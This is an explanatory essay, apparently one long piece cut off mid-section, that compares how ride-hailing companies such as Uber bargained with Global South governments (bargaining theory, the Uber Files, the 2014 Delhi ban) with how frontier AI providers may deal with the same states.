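# How ride-hailing platforms negotiated with states in the Global South, and what it implies for AI

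## Ride-hailing companies, AI providers and the governments they deal with

Ride-hailing platforms match passengers with drivers through a phone app, set or suggest the fare and keep a share of it. From 2013, Uber, Careem, Bolt and several competitors opened in cities across the Global South, which here means the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America together with the much richer Gulf states. They often started before any law covered their service, then bargained with governments over bans, prices, licences and data. Frontier AI providers, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, now deal with many of the same governments. The ride-hailing record is longer and better documented, so it offers some guidance on how AI providers' dealings may go where the conditions that decided the earlier cases also hold.

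### How a ride-hailing platform earns money

A passenger enters a destination, the app shows a price and offers the trip to nearby drivers, and one of them accepts. Uber's *2025 Annual Report* describes the drivers as independent providers of rides, and the first risk it lists is that the law might class them as employees instead. Uber had about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025 and operated in more than 15,000 cities, or a little over two employees per city.

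The company does not supply the cars either. *Ride-sharing platforms in developing countries* (Eisenmeier, 2018) draws on 32 interviews with Uber drivers and regulators in Mexico City and on figures from the company. About 60 per cent of Uber's drivers in Mexico rented their car, usually from a small investor who owned several and looked for a deposit or a blank cheque from the driver before handing over the keys. Of the drivers in the sample who owned their car, half had bought it to register it with a platform. Local people had therefore put up most of the money tied up in the service in Mexico, which matters for any theory of how a foreign company's bargaining power changes once it has invested.

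Uber's share of a fare depends on the market. *Revenue Recognition*, a note to the company's 2025 accounts, describes two methods. In some places Uber takes a fixed percentage of the fare as commission. In others the passenger agrees to a price in advance, the driver earns a rate for the time and distance actually driven, and Uber keeps the difference. For example, if the passenger accepts a price of 100 and the driver earns 72, Uber keeps 28. If heavy traffic raises the driver's earnings to 90, Uber keeps 10. To work out Uber's share under this second method, an official needs both figures for every trip, whereas a fixed commission is stated in the contract.

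When passengers pay in cash, the driver collects the whole fare and owes the company its fee, instead of the company collecting the fare and paying the driver. Uber records its fee as revenue only once the driver has paid it, because Uber does not count on receiving it. inDrive, a competitor that began in Russia, goes further by letting passengers propose a fare and drivers accept it or name another. The passenger then pays the driver directly.

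In 2018 Uber's commission was 25 per cent in both Mexico City and Accra. By Eisenmeier's figures, a driver who took in 1,000 pesos a day, six days a week, paid between 1,500 and 2,800 pesos of the weekly 6,000 in car rent. If the 6,000 is the sum of the fares before commission, Uber took another 1,500, and the driver kept between 1,700 and 3,000 before fuel. On the same assumption, a 15 per cent commission would have left the driver 600 pesos more, an increase of a fifth to a third. Drivers protest over small changes in commission because those changes make a large difference to the income of anyone renting a car.

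Uber's early prices in Mexico City were a poor guide to its later ones. Eisenmeier thinks that Uber probably lost money there at first, because it kept fares and commissions low and offered promotions to both riders and drivers, and that it raised fares and commissions once it had secured its market share. One survey put its share of Mexico's ride-hailing market at 87 per cent by 2017.

### Taxi permits, fixed fares and the offices behind them

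Governments usually regulate taxis by requiring permits and fixing fares. Permits let a city limit the number of cabs, check drivers and vehicles, and collect a fee. Fixed fares spare passengers from haggling. Where a city caps the number of permits, they acquire a market price. In Melbourne, permits sold for 168,000 to 270,000 US dollars before a reform in 2018, according to *E-Hail Regulation in Global Cities* (Joshi, Cowan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of thirteen cities. Owners who have paid that much have a lot to lose from a competitor who needs no permit.

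*Digital Platforms, ICT-Mediated Mobility Services and Emerging Smart Mobility Ecosystems* (Acheampong, Boateng and colleagues, 2025), a review of sixty publications on African cities, describes the rules and charges that taxi drivers faced in Ghana. They needed a commercial licence and authorisation from the transport ministry and the local assembly. Their cars were inspected twice a year, compared with once for the private cars on the apps. They also paid for insurance twice a year and paid daily tolls to the transport unions to use terminals. Unions and government negotiated taxi fares, while the platforms set their own. Taxi drivers in Mexico City made a similar complaint, that Uber's drivers needed neither a transport licence nor an annual vehicle check.

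Ride-hailing apps entered taxi markets that were already disorderly. Mexico City had an estimated 40,000 illegal taxis beside its 139,500 legal ones in 2017, so more than one in five ran without a permit. Uganda's motorcycle taxis were informal before the apps arrived, and Mallett (2025), in *The plat-formalisation fallacy*, found that riders who joined an app came no closer to formal status in any meaningful way. Heeks, Gomez Morantes and colleagues, who studied taxi markets in Colombia and South Africa, count ineffective regulation among the "institutional voids" that platforms promised to fill. A company that recorded every trip could present itself as an improvement on the existing system, and in some places that was a reasonable claim.

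Authority over ride-hailing companies was split among several government bodies. Brazil treats economic regulation as a federal matter, which left São Paulo with little direct power over the apps. But the city controls its roads, so in May 2016 it began charging the companies for each kilometre their cars drove with a passenger. In Mexico, the federal competition commission recommended in 2015 that authorities recognise the apps as a new form of transport, and a month later Mexico City's mobility secretariat legalised them. In India, the state of Maharashtra regulates ride-hailing in Mumbai, but national bodies have also intervened. The national government ordered panic buttons for taxis and app cars after a driver raped a passenger in Delhi, and the Supreme Court told Delhi's taxis and app cars to switch to natural gas. Police and security services are also interested in the platforms, because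 their servers record who went where and when.

Because authority is spread across offices, a company's agreement with the transport ministry does not bind a judge or a mayor. But a company that dislikes one office's decision can take it to another. Uber, for example, sued over São Paulo's road charge, which at first set higher rates for larger companies. In 2019 the case was still pending and the higher rates were not in force.

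### The companies

Five companies recur in these dealings. Uber, by far the largest, handled more than 40 million trips a day, including food deliveries, for 202 million monthly users at the end of 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026). The entry years below come from Joshi and colleagues and refer to single cities, so a company may have opened elsewhere in the same country earlier.

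| Company | Home country | Founded | Entry years or present reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | United States | 2009 | Mexico City 2013; São Paulo and Mumbai 2014; Accra 2016 |
| Careem | United Arab Emirates | 2012 | More than 70 cities in the Middle East, Africa and Pakistan |
| Bolt (formerly Taxify) | Estonia | 2013 | Accra 2017 |
| Didi | China | 2012 | São Paulo 2018, by buying the local company 99; Mexico City 2018 |
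| inDrive | Russia, now United States | 2013 | 47 countries |

Some companies in the home-country column have ties to more than one country. Uber owns all of Careem's ride-hailing business, while the Emirati telecoms group e& holds a bare majority of Careem's other services. inDrive started in Yakutsk in Siberia and now has its head office in California. These ties affect which home government (that of the country where a company is based) might take its side in a dispute with a host government (that of a country where it offers its service).

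A company's legal seat can be in yet another country. *Uber's exit in Tanzania signals a new era of accountability*, an opinion piece in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, says that Uber's user contracts in East Africa fell under Dutch law. It criticises global platforms for avoiding local incorporation while local start-ups have to incorporate and meet every tax and licensing duty. The piece is partisan, but a company with little local presence is harder to tax or fine.

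### Regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to write rules for an industry, monitor it and enforce the rules. *Governance and Regulation of Ride-hailing Services in Emerging Markets* (Perez Jaramillo and Nieto, 2021), a technical note for the Inter-American Development Bank, similarly divides regulators' difficulties with ride-hailing into understanding, monitoring, evaluating and regulating it.

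Governments took time to write rules for ride-hailing, and the companies often helped. Uber opened in Accra in mid-2016. Ghana's vehicle licensing authority issued its first rules specific to ride-hailing in 2019, according to Joshi and colleagues, or in January 2020, according to Acheampong and colleagues. It consulted only the three biggest companies, Uber, Bolt and Yango.

Monitoring was even weaker. In 2019 Accra collected no data on ride-hailing, and Mumbai required none on individual trips. Even the number of drivers was uncertain. Joshi and colleagues report 300 Uber drivers in Accra in 2019, while a study cited by Acheampong and colleagues reports about 3,000 in all of Ghana in 2016. The different areas and years hardly explain a tenfold gap, since the business was growing. New York, by contrast, had a taxi commission of 600 people, which received the time, place, route and fare of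 every trip, as well as the driver's pay.

Governments sometimes failed to enforce the rules they made. Mexico City banned cash payment for app rides in 2015, but companies ignored the ban after successfully challenging similar ones elsewhere, and by 2019 they took cash openly. São Paulo required platforms to share their trip data with the city. Most complied, but Uber refused to comply fully, and changes of government left the city short of staff to oversee the scheme.

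Shutting a service down takes much less knowledge than regulating it. A government can order telecoms operators to block an app, or send police to seize cars at the roadside, without knowing anything about commissions or trip lengths. China blocks foreign websites across the whole country, but its local governments have struggled to monitor ride-hailing companies. A 2016 national law allows them to collect data from these companies, yet in 2019 few did, because many lacked the technical infrastructure. A government with strong police and weak regulators can credibly threaten to end a service, but if the company then promises to lower its commission or vet its drivers, officials may have no way to check whether it has done so.

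### What frontier AI providers sell

A frontier AI provider sells the use of a model that runs in its own or a partner's data centre. Most people use the model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which has a free version and a paid subscription. Software developers use a programming interface, which lets their programs send text to the model and receive its answers, and they pay by volume. A bank in Lagos can build a customer service on such an interface without its customers knowing whose model answers them. Customers can also buy access to models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, alongside storage and computing, in which case their contract and bill are with the cloud company.

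A government that wants control can block a consumer AI app much as it would block a ride-hailing app. But a model offered through a programming interface is built into other products, many of them local, and blocking it would break those products too.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models on public sale come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all Californian companies. Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind but lead in open-weight models, which users can download and run without the developer's consent or servers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) stresses that a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres, and describes building such models as unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

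### Why compare them

Ride-hailing companies and AI providers are foreign to most countries in the Global South, and they deliver digital services that need few local employees. Both industries also grew faster than officials could keep up with. Uber's active drivers in Mexico City rose from 15,000 in October 2015 to about 83,000 in November 2017, and middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

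Laws on AI also lag behind the technology. According to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, thirteen African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, none of them legally binding. Bills in Nigeria and Kenya were still pending, and critics said the Kenyan bill lacked effective enforcement. The World Bank advises governments to start from voluntary industry standards and to apply existing laws where markets fail to protect people. That is sensible for a state short of regulatory capacity, but it lets the industry write much of the first draft of the rules, as Ghana did with its three platforms.

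Unlike ride-hailing, AI needs no local drivers or cars, so a provider can enter a country without anyone there buying a vehicle to work for it, and can leave without putting drivers out of work. Governments are also customers for AI in health care, schools and farm advice, which they seldom were for ride-hailing. AI's risks are wider too. A ride-hailing service can harm its passengers, its drivers and a city's traffic, while the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists unemployment, misinformation, discrimination, pollution and the loss of indigenous knowledge as risks of AI.

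## How bargaining power between a foreign company and a state is analysed

A foreign company and a host government bargain because the company wants customers and the government may want the service, tax revenue or jobs the company brings. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for who gets the better terms, and they disagree about whether a company's bargaining position weakens or strengthens the longer it stays.

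### Fallbacks and the Nash bargaining rule

A party's fallback is what it still has if the talks fail. A ride-hailing company's fallback might be the profit from putting the same money and staff into another country, and the government's might be the taxis and buses that would carry the passengers instead. Neither side has reason to accept less than its fallback, so they bargain over the surplus, which is the value a deal adds beyond the two fallbacks combined.

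The usual rule for dividing the surplus comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which lists conditions that an agreement between two rational parties should meet. They should not settle on terms if other terms would be better for both. Ruling out terms they would not have chosen should not change the agreement. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Nash proved that only one agreement meets these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the sides can pay each other in money, and each values every extra dollar about as much as the last, each gets its fallback plus half of the surplus.

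The figures below are invented. A deal between a platform and a country is worth 100 a year in total, and only the fallbacks change from row to row.

| Invented case | Company's fallback | Country's fallback | Surplus | Company gets | Country gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| A rival offers the country 60 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| The company has sunk money | −20 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
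| Both a rival and sunk money | −20 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| Local people have sunk money | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |

At the start, the two sides split the surplus of 70 equally. A rival's offer then costs the company 20 a year, even if the country never accepts it. Sunk money is money the company has spent and cannot recover. Suppose the company borrowed to build something it can neither sell nor move, and owes its lenders 20 a year whether or not it operates. The 100 that the two sides divide is what remains after that payment. Walking away would now mean a loss, so the company accepts 30 instead of 45.

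Nash also assumed that the two sides bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. Host governments often lack that knowledge. An official who cannot see a platform's fares and driver payments does not know whether a deal is worth 100 or 60, so the company, which does know, can claim that a lower commission would ruin it.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, modelled the talks as a series of offers and counter-offers and found that the more patient side gets more. If the company discounts future income at 10 per cent a year and the government at 20 per cent, the company takes two thirds of the surplus, or about 57 of the 100 in the starting position. A minister facing a strike or an election may be impatient, but so may a platform that is spending its investors' money to win a market.

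Their model also separates what a side earns during the talks from what it would get by leaving them for good. Income during the talks works like the fallback in Nash's rule. An offer from elsewhere matters only if it beats the share the side would have got anyway. The country in the example already expected 55, so if a rival offers 60, the company has to match it and keeps 40, instead of the 25 it would keep if the rival's offer counted as the country's fallback. A rival's offer of 50 would change nothing. Which result is more realistic depends on whether the country can use the rival during the dispute. If three apps already run in a city, passengers can switch at once and the larger shift is plausible. If the government would first have to break off the talks and sign with another supplier, the smaller shift is plausible. Binmore and colleagues warn that small changes in the rules of the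 talks can change such results.

Whether a platform keeps running during a dispute matters for the same reason. A company that keeps carrying passengers while it argues about a licence can afford to wait, but once the police or the telecoms operators stop the service, every week of delay costs it money.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described how a company's bargaining position weakens after it invests. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) traces the idea through Vernon's books, beginning with *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which applied it to natural resources. Before it invests, a mining company can choose among several countries and has capital and skills that the government lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine exists, the company cannot move it. Local people learn the trade, and local firms may become able to run the mine. If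 profits are higher than expected and flow abroad, politicians ask why the country accepted such terms. The government then raises taxes or, at the extreme, seizes the mine. In the invented figures, money the company cannot recover and a local competitor together cut its share from 45 to 10.

The nationalisations of the early 1970s seemed to support Vernon's argument, although some companies protected themselves. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler) describes Theodore Moran's study of two American copper companies in Chile. When the government nationalised Kennecott in 1971, the company's allies in Chile and abroad helped it obtain nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing.

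Evidence that companies lose bargaining power over time is much weaker in manufacturing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 countries. Bargaining power helped to explain the terms that companies got, but companies did not generally lose it over time. It could shift to the host government where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the parent's global operations. Where the technology kept changing, the company's bargaining power eroded very slowly and could even grow. Kobrin measured success by the foreign parent's ownership share, which some governments then restricted. Mexico, for instance, limited most foreign owners to 49 per cent. Ownership share is a poor guide to disputes over commissions or data.

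Eden and colleagues also describe a 1979 study of foreign car makers in Mexico, in which Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found the reverse of Vernon's sequence. The government was strongest at the start, because the companies wanted access to the Mexican market. The companies gained power once they had close ties to local suppliers and buyers. Ride-hailing companies also come for customers, so the car makers are a closer parallel than the copper mines. But many platforms started operating without asking permission, so governments could not demand anything in return for letting them in.

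Müllner and Puck (2018), in *Towards a holistic framework of MNE–state bargaining*, list four ways a multinational enterprise (MNE) can shift the balance of bargaining power in its favour. It can keep its own sunk costs low, find better alternatives for itself, raise the host government's sunk costs, or make it harder for the government to reach other investors and buyers. Their case is the Venezuelan oil industry, but the list fits platforms well. Uber kept its sunk costs low in Mexico because drivers and small investors bought the cars. Those local sunk costs fall on citizens rather than the treasury, and a car keeps some resale value, so the effect depends on whether drivers can make their losses matter to ministers. If they can, the country's fallback drops. In the last row of the table, it drops from 20 to 0 and the company's share rises to 55.

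A frontier AI provider that sells access from servers abroad has even less in the country for a government to seize, although a local data centre would change that.

### Repeated bargaining over many policies

By the early 2000s most scholars of international business thought Vernon's model was no longer useful, because governments were competing for foreign investment and seldom negotiated over entry. Eden and colleagues responded with the political bargaining model. It keeps Vernon's focus on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drops his assumptions that the important bargain happens at entry and that the company's position must then weaken. In this model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over the policies that affect an industry. The value of a resource depends on how much the other side wants it and whether they could get it elsewhere. Treaties, earlier contracts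 and political weakness can stop a party from using its strength. Success is measured by how close each side comes to its own goals, so both can win.

The model also allows for more than two parties. In Canada, the three big American car makers had become insiders by the time Asian producers arrived, and the two groups competed for the government's favour. A platform that has already paid for a licence may likewise prefer strict rules for later entrants.

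The model's weakness is that it includes so many factors, without specifying how much each one counts, that a researcher can use it to explain almost any outcome afterwards. Its clearest predictions for a platform are that no settlement will be final and that the company may win on fares while losing on data. Eden and colleagues keep Vernon's pattern as a rare special case.

### Home governments

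The company's home government can bargain too. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, describes two tiers of bargaining. In the upper tier, the home and host governments negotiate general rules on foreign investment, directly or through international bodies. In the lower tier, the company and the host government bargain within those rules. How far the rules open a market to foreign companies depends on the two countries and the industry.

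The upper tier can change the fallbacks in the lower one. If a treaty lets a company claim compensation before arbitrators, a government gains less by seizing its assets. In the invented example, full compensation would restore the company's fallback from −20 to 10 and raise its share from 30 to 45. The company's home government can also put pressure on the host government directly. Eden and colleagues cite Barbara Jenkins's study of Canada's National Energy Program, which foreign oil companies defeated by enlisting the United States government, moving rigs out of the country and cancelling investments. The companies did all of this at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the American pressure achieved on its own.

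A company with few local assets benefits less from protection against seizure than from a home government willing to link its dispute with the host state to something else the host wants, such as trade or aid. But the home government has its own aims and can forbid a sale the company wants to make.

### Rulers with interests of their own

Nash's rule treats a country as a single party, but a minister or ruler does the bargaining and may not want what the public wants. Suppose one deal is worth 55 to the country and 2 to the minister, in money or popularity, while another is worth 35 to the country and 5 to the minister. A self-interested minister signs the second. Eden and colleagues add that the more officials can demand a bribe, the riskier the negotiation becomes for the company.

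Self-interest can also make a ruler tougher. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* models the dealings between a developing country and a multinational corporation (MNC) that extracts its resources. In the model, keeping more of the resource income in the country always benefits the incumbent, whether in a democracy or an autocracy. The company can foresee this, which creates a hold-up problem, where the side that has to invest first may invest too little because it fears the other will change the terms afterwards.

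Unlike a mining company, a ride-hailing platform has no mine to tax, and its commissions may be small compared with a state's other income. But the state's security service may value the platform's trip records more than the treasury values the tax. The platform's best offer to the government may therefore be access to those records, which does nothing for passengers or drivers.

### Power from dependent users and drivers

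Political scientists have usually traced business influence either to lobbying and donations or to politicians' fear that companies will take their investment and jobs elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that neither explains the influence of the largest internet platforms. They attribute it to what they call platform power, which comes from having a large number of people rely on a service every day. Politicians hesitate to pass any rule that might take such a service away, even if the company makes no threat. The company can also ask its users to oppose a rule. Uber, for example, added a tab to its app that let passengers object to a city government's plans by pressing a button.

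This support fails when a dispute sets users against the company, as the Facebook privacy scandal of 2018 did for a time, or when people judge the matter as citizens rather than customers. In Denmark the argument over Uber centred on tax evasion by drivers. The largest union paid for comic films in which the colleagues and mother-in-law of an Uber enthusiast point out what the service costs the welfare state. The films drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument.

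Users must also be voters in the place where the decision is made. Airbnb's guests are mostly visitors, which helps to explain why mayors restricted it more than they restricted Uber. Some decisions are also made by unelected officials. Facebook spent 45 million dollars on a publicity campaign in India for Free Basics, a free but limited set of internet services for phones. In February 2016 the telecoms regulator ruled against it because pricing some internet traffic differently broke the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. Facebook's defeat in India is Culpepper and Thelen's main case from outside the rich democracies. They say that platforms are too new for a systematic test.

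Valdez (2023), in *The politics of Uber*, objects that customers are not the only people who come to depend on platforms. Drivers need the app for their income, other businesses build on it, and public bodies use its data or pay the platform to run late-night transport. Valdez calls this infrastructural power, and argues that it grows only where existing rules leave a platform room to expand. New York did not cap the number of hire cars, and Uber spread quickly. Madrid allowed one hire-car licence for every thirty taxi licences. Berlin's rules were so strict that Uber could only offer an app for booking ordinary taxis. Uber stayed in all three cities, adapting as little as it could while fighting the rules, a strategy Valdez calls contentious compliance.

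Regulation of Uber was lightest in New York and strictest in Berlin, as the argument implies. But New York temporarily tightened its rules when Uber was most powerful there. A strong taxi lobby could also explain why a city had strict rules before Uber and kept them afterwards, so three cities are too few to show that dependence on the platform caused the differences in regulation.

Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, doubts that earlier rules decide the outcome. Sweden regulated taxis less than the United States before Uber arrived but restricted Uber more afterwards. Thelen attributes the difference to the issue that people fought over and the allies it brought together. In American cities the dispute was about consumer choice, and Uber mobilised its passengers. In Germany the taxi association took the dispute to the courts and the transport authorities before Uber had many passengers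 to mobilise. In Sweden, as in Denmark, the issue was tax, which united taxi firms, unions and the tax authorities. Thelen and Valdez disagree partly because Thelen compares taxi rules, while Valdez compares the rules for pre-booked cars with drivers.

### Where the predictions conflict

The table applies each explanation to a company with few local assets and many local users.

| Explanation | What decides the terms | Expected result for such a company |
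|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule | Both sides' fallbacks | Does well where users have no good substitute, and badly where a rival is ready |
| Obsolescing bargain | Assets the company cannot move | Keeps its early terms unless local competitors catch up |
| Political bargaining | Goals, resources and constraints in each round | Wins some issues, loses others, and never settles for good |
| Two-tier bargaining | Rules and pressure between governments | Does better if its home government is strong and willing to help |
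| Self-interested rulers | What the negotiator gains personally | Gets good terms if it can offer the ruler something, whatever users want |
| Platform and infrastructural power | Dependence of users, drivers and public bodies | Grows stronger as it spreads, if the rules let it spread |

The theories disagree most about the effect of time. Vernon argues that it helps the government, because the company's assets accumulate inside the country, while Culpepper, Thelen and Valdez argue that it helps the company, because users come to depend on it. Both effects can apply to the same company, and which is larger then depends on whether users have a substitute. Passengers may depend on ride-hailing without depending on Uber, because they can install another app in minutes. A government can therefore ban one platform with little backlash if others are running, but banning all of them would anger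 everyone who relies on the service. People can switch AI chatbots almost as easily, but a local firm that has built its product on one provider's model would be disrupted more by a switch.

The value of a threat to leave is also in dispute. A company with few assets can leave at little expense, which suggests a strong position. Valdez considers the threat empty, because a platform has to be in a city to earn anything there, and because travellers who expect the app to work everywhere make each city worth more to the others. In the invented example, the company gets 45 from the deal and could get 10 elsewhere. If the government demands another 5, leaving would mean giving up 40 to get 10, so the government can ignore the threat. Binmore and colleagues argue more generally that a threat counts only if carrying it out would be in the interest of whoever makes it. By that test, the company's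 threat becomes credible only when the terms leave it with less than 10, or when it fears that other governments will copy the demand. Uber did leave Tanzania, so the threat is not always empty.

Culpepper and Thelen expect platform power to depend on representative democracy, because it works through politicians who fear losing votes. Several governments that ride-hailing companies dealt with, including the Gulf monarchies, do not face that risk. Users there could still matter if a ban led to unrest, or if the ruling family and its officials used the app, but neither gives a company the kind of support that Uber could mobilise in an American city.

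## Starting service before the law allows it

A ride-hailing company that opened without permission could put off bargaining until closing the service would leave passengers without rides and drivers without income. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the American law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase for any business whose plans depend on changing the law. They expect the approach to suit companies that have plenty of money, can grow fast and appeal to both rich and poor customers, especially when they try to change state and local laws through politics rather than in court. They also see some public benefit in it. A licensing rule may protect a few sellers at the expense of many scattered buyers, and a company with a profit at stake has a reason to organise those buyers, though it will do so for its own ends.

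### From launch to bargaining

The company opens without a permit and argues that it does not need one. Uber's usual argument was that it only connected passengers with drivers, so taxi rules did not apply to it. In the Philippines, the law neither provided for ride-sharing nor prohibited it, according to *Ubering While Poor* (Ramizo 2021), a thesis on Manila and Jakarta. The service grows while officials work out which rule applies and whom to charge. Uber entered 31 countries in 2014, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). When a consultant preparing the Polish launch asked for guidance that year, a company lobbyist replied that there were no case studies, and that Uber launched and then ran into legal trouble.

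Subsidies speed up a platform's growth. Uber gave passengers discounts and paid drivers bonuses, then withdrew the bonuses. In Cape Town it cut a bonus of $4 a trip to almost nothing between 2014 and 2015, and the city became one of its most profitable markets. Suppose a trip cost $6 and Uber's commission was 25 per cent (both figures are invented). With the bonus, Uber would earn $1.50 and pay out $4, losing $2.50, while the driver would get $8.50. Without it, Uber would keep $1.50 and the driver would get $4.50, a little over half as much. Uber's manager for the region told ICIJ's partners that such incentives are common in any growing business.

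By then many drivers have borrowed to buy a car or signed an expensive lease. Uber drivers in South Africa were still struggling to pay their leases during the pandemic. The payments last for years, longer than the bonus, so a driver who joined for the early rates cannot easily leave when those rates fall.

When officials finally act, the company brings its users into the dispute. Unlike any taxi association, it has contact details for every passenger and driver. In Manila, Uber emailed passengers asking them to spread a hashtag against government fines, and Grab, its main rival in Southeast Asia, showed users a petition when they opened the app. Officials there had also let the business grow for a long time. When they held a proper inquiry in 2017, they were astonished to learn that the two companies provided 300,000 trips a day. The government ordered them to stop adding drivers, but both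 kept adding thousands, arguing that commuters needed them.

### The Uber Files

Much of what outsiders know about these methods comes from the Uber Files, a collection of more than 124,000 internal records from 2013 to 2017, about two thirds of them emails. Mark MacGann, Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016, leaked them to the Guardian, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

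Uber executives knew that they were often breaking the law. While governments were trying to close the service in Thailand and India, Uber's head of global communications told a colleague outright that the company was illegal. A proposed budget for 2016 set aside $90 million for lobbying and related activities worldwide. Uber and an advisory firm compiled lists of more than 1,850 current and former officials, think tanks and citizens' groups that Uber hoped to influence in 29 countries and the European Union. Its executives met public officials more than a hundred times between 2014 and 2016, and the company courted the royal family in Saudi Arabia. The records also describe staff hampering official inspections in several countries, including India.

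ICIJ's journalists matched calendar entries with emails and public registers to confirm that the meetings took place, so the count of meetings is fairly solid. The $90 million figure is weaker evidence because it was proposed spending. In *How we unearthed Uber's controversial playbook from a cache of employee communications*, ICIJ calls the leak a small slice of a larger reality. The records omit some countries where Uber worked, and they stop in 2017. They also came from a lobbyist whose region excluded Asia and Latin America, which may partly explain why so much of the reporting concerns Europe.

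Messages between colleagues are good evidence of what people intended, but not of what they achieved. In an email, a policy specialist described a trip to the United Arab Emirates that David Plouffe, who had managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, made for Uber as a way to improve the company's image. She later said that his meetings "didn't prevent or delay anything". She had a reason to play them down, but nothing ICIJ has reported about the trip contradicts her.

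Uber did not dispute the documents. Its *Statement on the ICIJ Investigation* acknowledged mistakes before 2017 and offered no excuses. It pointed out that Dara Khosrowshahi had since replaced Travis Kalanick as chief executive, that 90 per cent of its employees had joined after the change, and that more than 10,000 cities now regulated it. A spokeswoman for Kalanick questioned the documents' authenticity and complained that ICIJ had refused to let his side review them.

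### Delhi

Uber started operating in India in 2013. In August 2014, Allen Penn, its head for Asia, told the India team to expect local and national trouble in almost every city, according to Outlook Business' *‘Uber Files’ Leak*. Penn also advised staff to stall officials and often refuse their requests, as Singh (2022) reported in *Uber tried to stonewall Indian government after Delhi cab rape, whistleblower revealed*.

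In December 2014 an Uber driver raped a passenger in Delhi. The driver, whom a court later sentenced to life in prison, was already facing charges in four other criminal cases, and Uber admitted that it had run no background checks on its Indian drivers. Mass protests followed, and on 8 December the city's transport department barred every web-based taxi service that had no licence, including Ola, Uber's main Indian rival.

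Inside Uber, managers blamed the state. MacGann wrote on the day of the ban that the driver had a valid licence and that the problem was the local licensing scheme. He had a point, because the Delhi police had given the driver a character certificate without finding the earlier accusations against him. But Uber had chosen to rely on that certificate. Two weeks later, Plouffe wrote that the company was "exceedingly vulnerable" on driver checks.

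Uber stopped for a few weeks, but by 23 January 2015 its cars were running again in Delhi without permission, while officials insisted that the ban stood and threatened to impound them. Kalra reported in *Uber restarts cab service in New Delhi after ban* that the company had agreed to apply for a radio taxi licence, which it had previously said did not apply to a technology company. It promised an emergency button in the app and readmitted only drivers whose police clearance had been verified again within the past six weeks. It also offered them 250 rupees, about four dollars, on top of every fare until the end of the month, according to DW's *Uber flouts Delhi ban* (2015). It could easily afford the bonus, having raised 1.6 billion dollars from clients of Goldman Sachs two days earlier.

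In early February Uber hired an outside firm, First Advantage, to verify the addresses of all its Indian drivers and search local court records and a national criminal database (Fortune, *Uber rolls out tougher driver background checks after India rape case*, 2015). The city still wanted the service closed and asked the central government to block the app on data networks. On 25 March a transport official conceded that Uber was defying the ban (quoted in DW, *India orders Uber taxis out, again*, 2015).

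In a case brought by Ola, the Delhi High Court set aside the transport department's December ban because the department had issued it without hearing the companies. The department nevertheless refused Uber a licence on 3 June because the company had not sworn that it was obeying the ban. On 8 July the judge in *Uber India Technology Private Limited vs Government Of Nct Of Delhi* (Manmohan, 2015) overturned the refusal. He held that a state may ban a trade outright only in exceptional cases and should otherwise regulate it. He did not grant a licence, but the department had to consider Uber's application afresh and tell the company within ten days what else it required. The department also had to release any cars it had seized, and it could attach lawful conditions to a licence.

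Uber was out of service in Delhi for at most six and a half weeks of the seven months between the ban notice and the judgment. Mohanty and Kalra's *High Court revokes ban on Uber in New Delhi* describes a brief halt in December and a return in January. Uber collected fares for the rest of the seven months, so the slow legal process did it little harm. Singh and Outlook Business, both writing in 2022, say the ban kept Uber off Delhi's roads for all seven months, but reports from the time contradict them.

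The government did get Uber to accept that it needed a licence and to begin checking its drivers. But when Indian Express journalists took 50 Uber rides for the 2022 investigation, the panic button that the company had promised after the rape was missing or did not work in 48 of them, according to ICIJ's *Highlights from Uber Files reporting around the globe*. India wrote national rules for such platforms only after this dispute.

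Delhi does not fit well with the idea that users protect a platform. Crowds were protesting against Uber, so it could hardly ask passengers to rally behind it. Instead, it kept operating despite the ban and relied on a judge's view of fair procedure, which a government with better lawyers might have satisfied.

Uber stayed longer in Argentina. It sought the support of Mauricio Macri in 2015, but as president he declined to meet its executives and sided with taxi drivers in their clashes with the company. In 2019 at least one part of the state nevertheless gave Uber tax breaks, although its legal position was still doubtful, and by 2022 it operated in 16 Argentine cities. ICIJ's account, which relies on reporting by the news site Infobae, gives no reason for the tax breaks.

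### Do drivers defend the platform?

Ramizo argues that drivers who buy their own cars to work for a platform come to defend it, because a ban would leave them with a loan to repay and no income.

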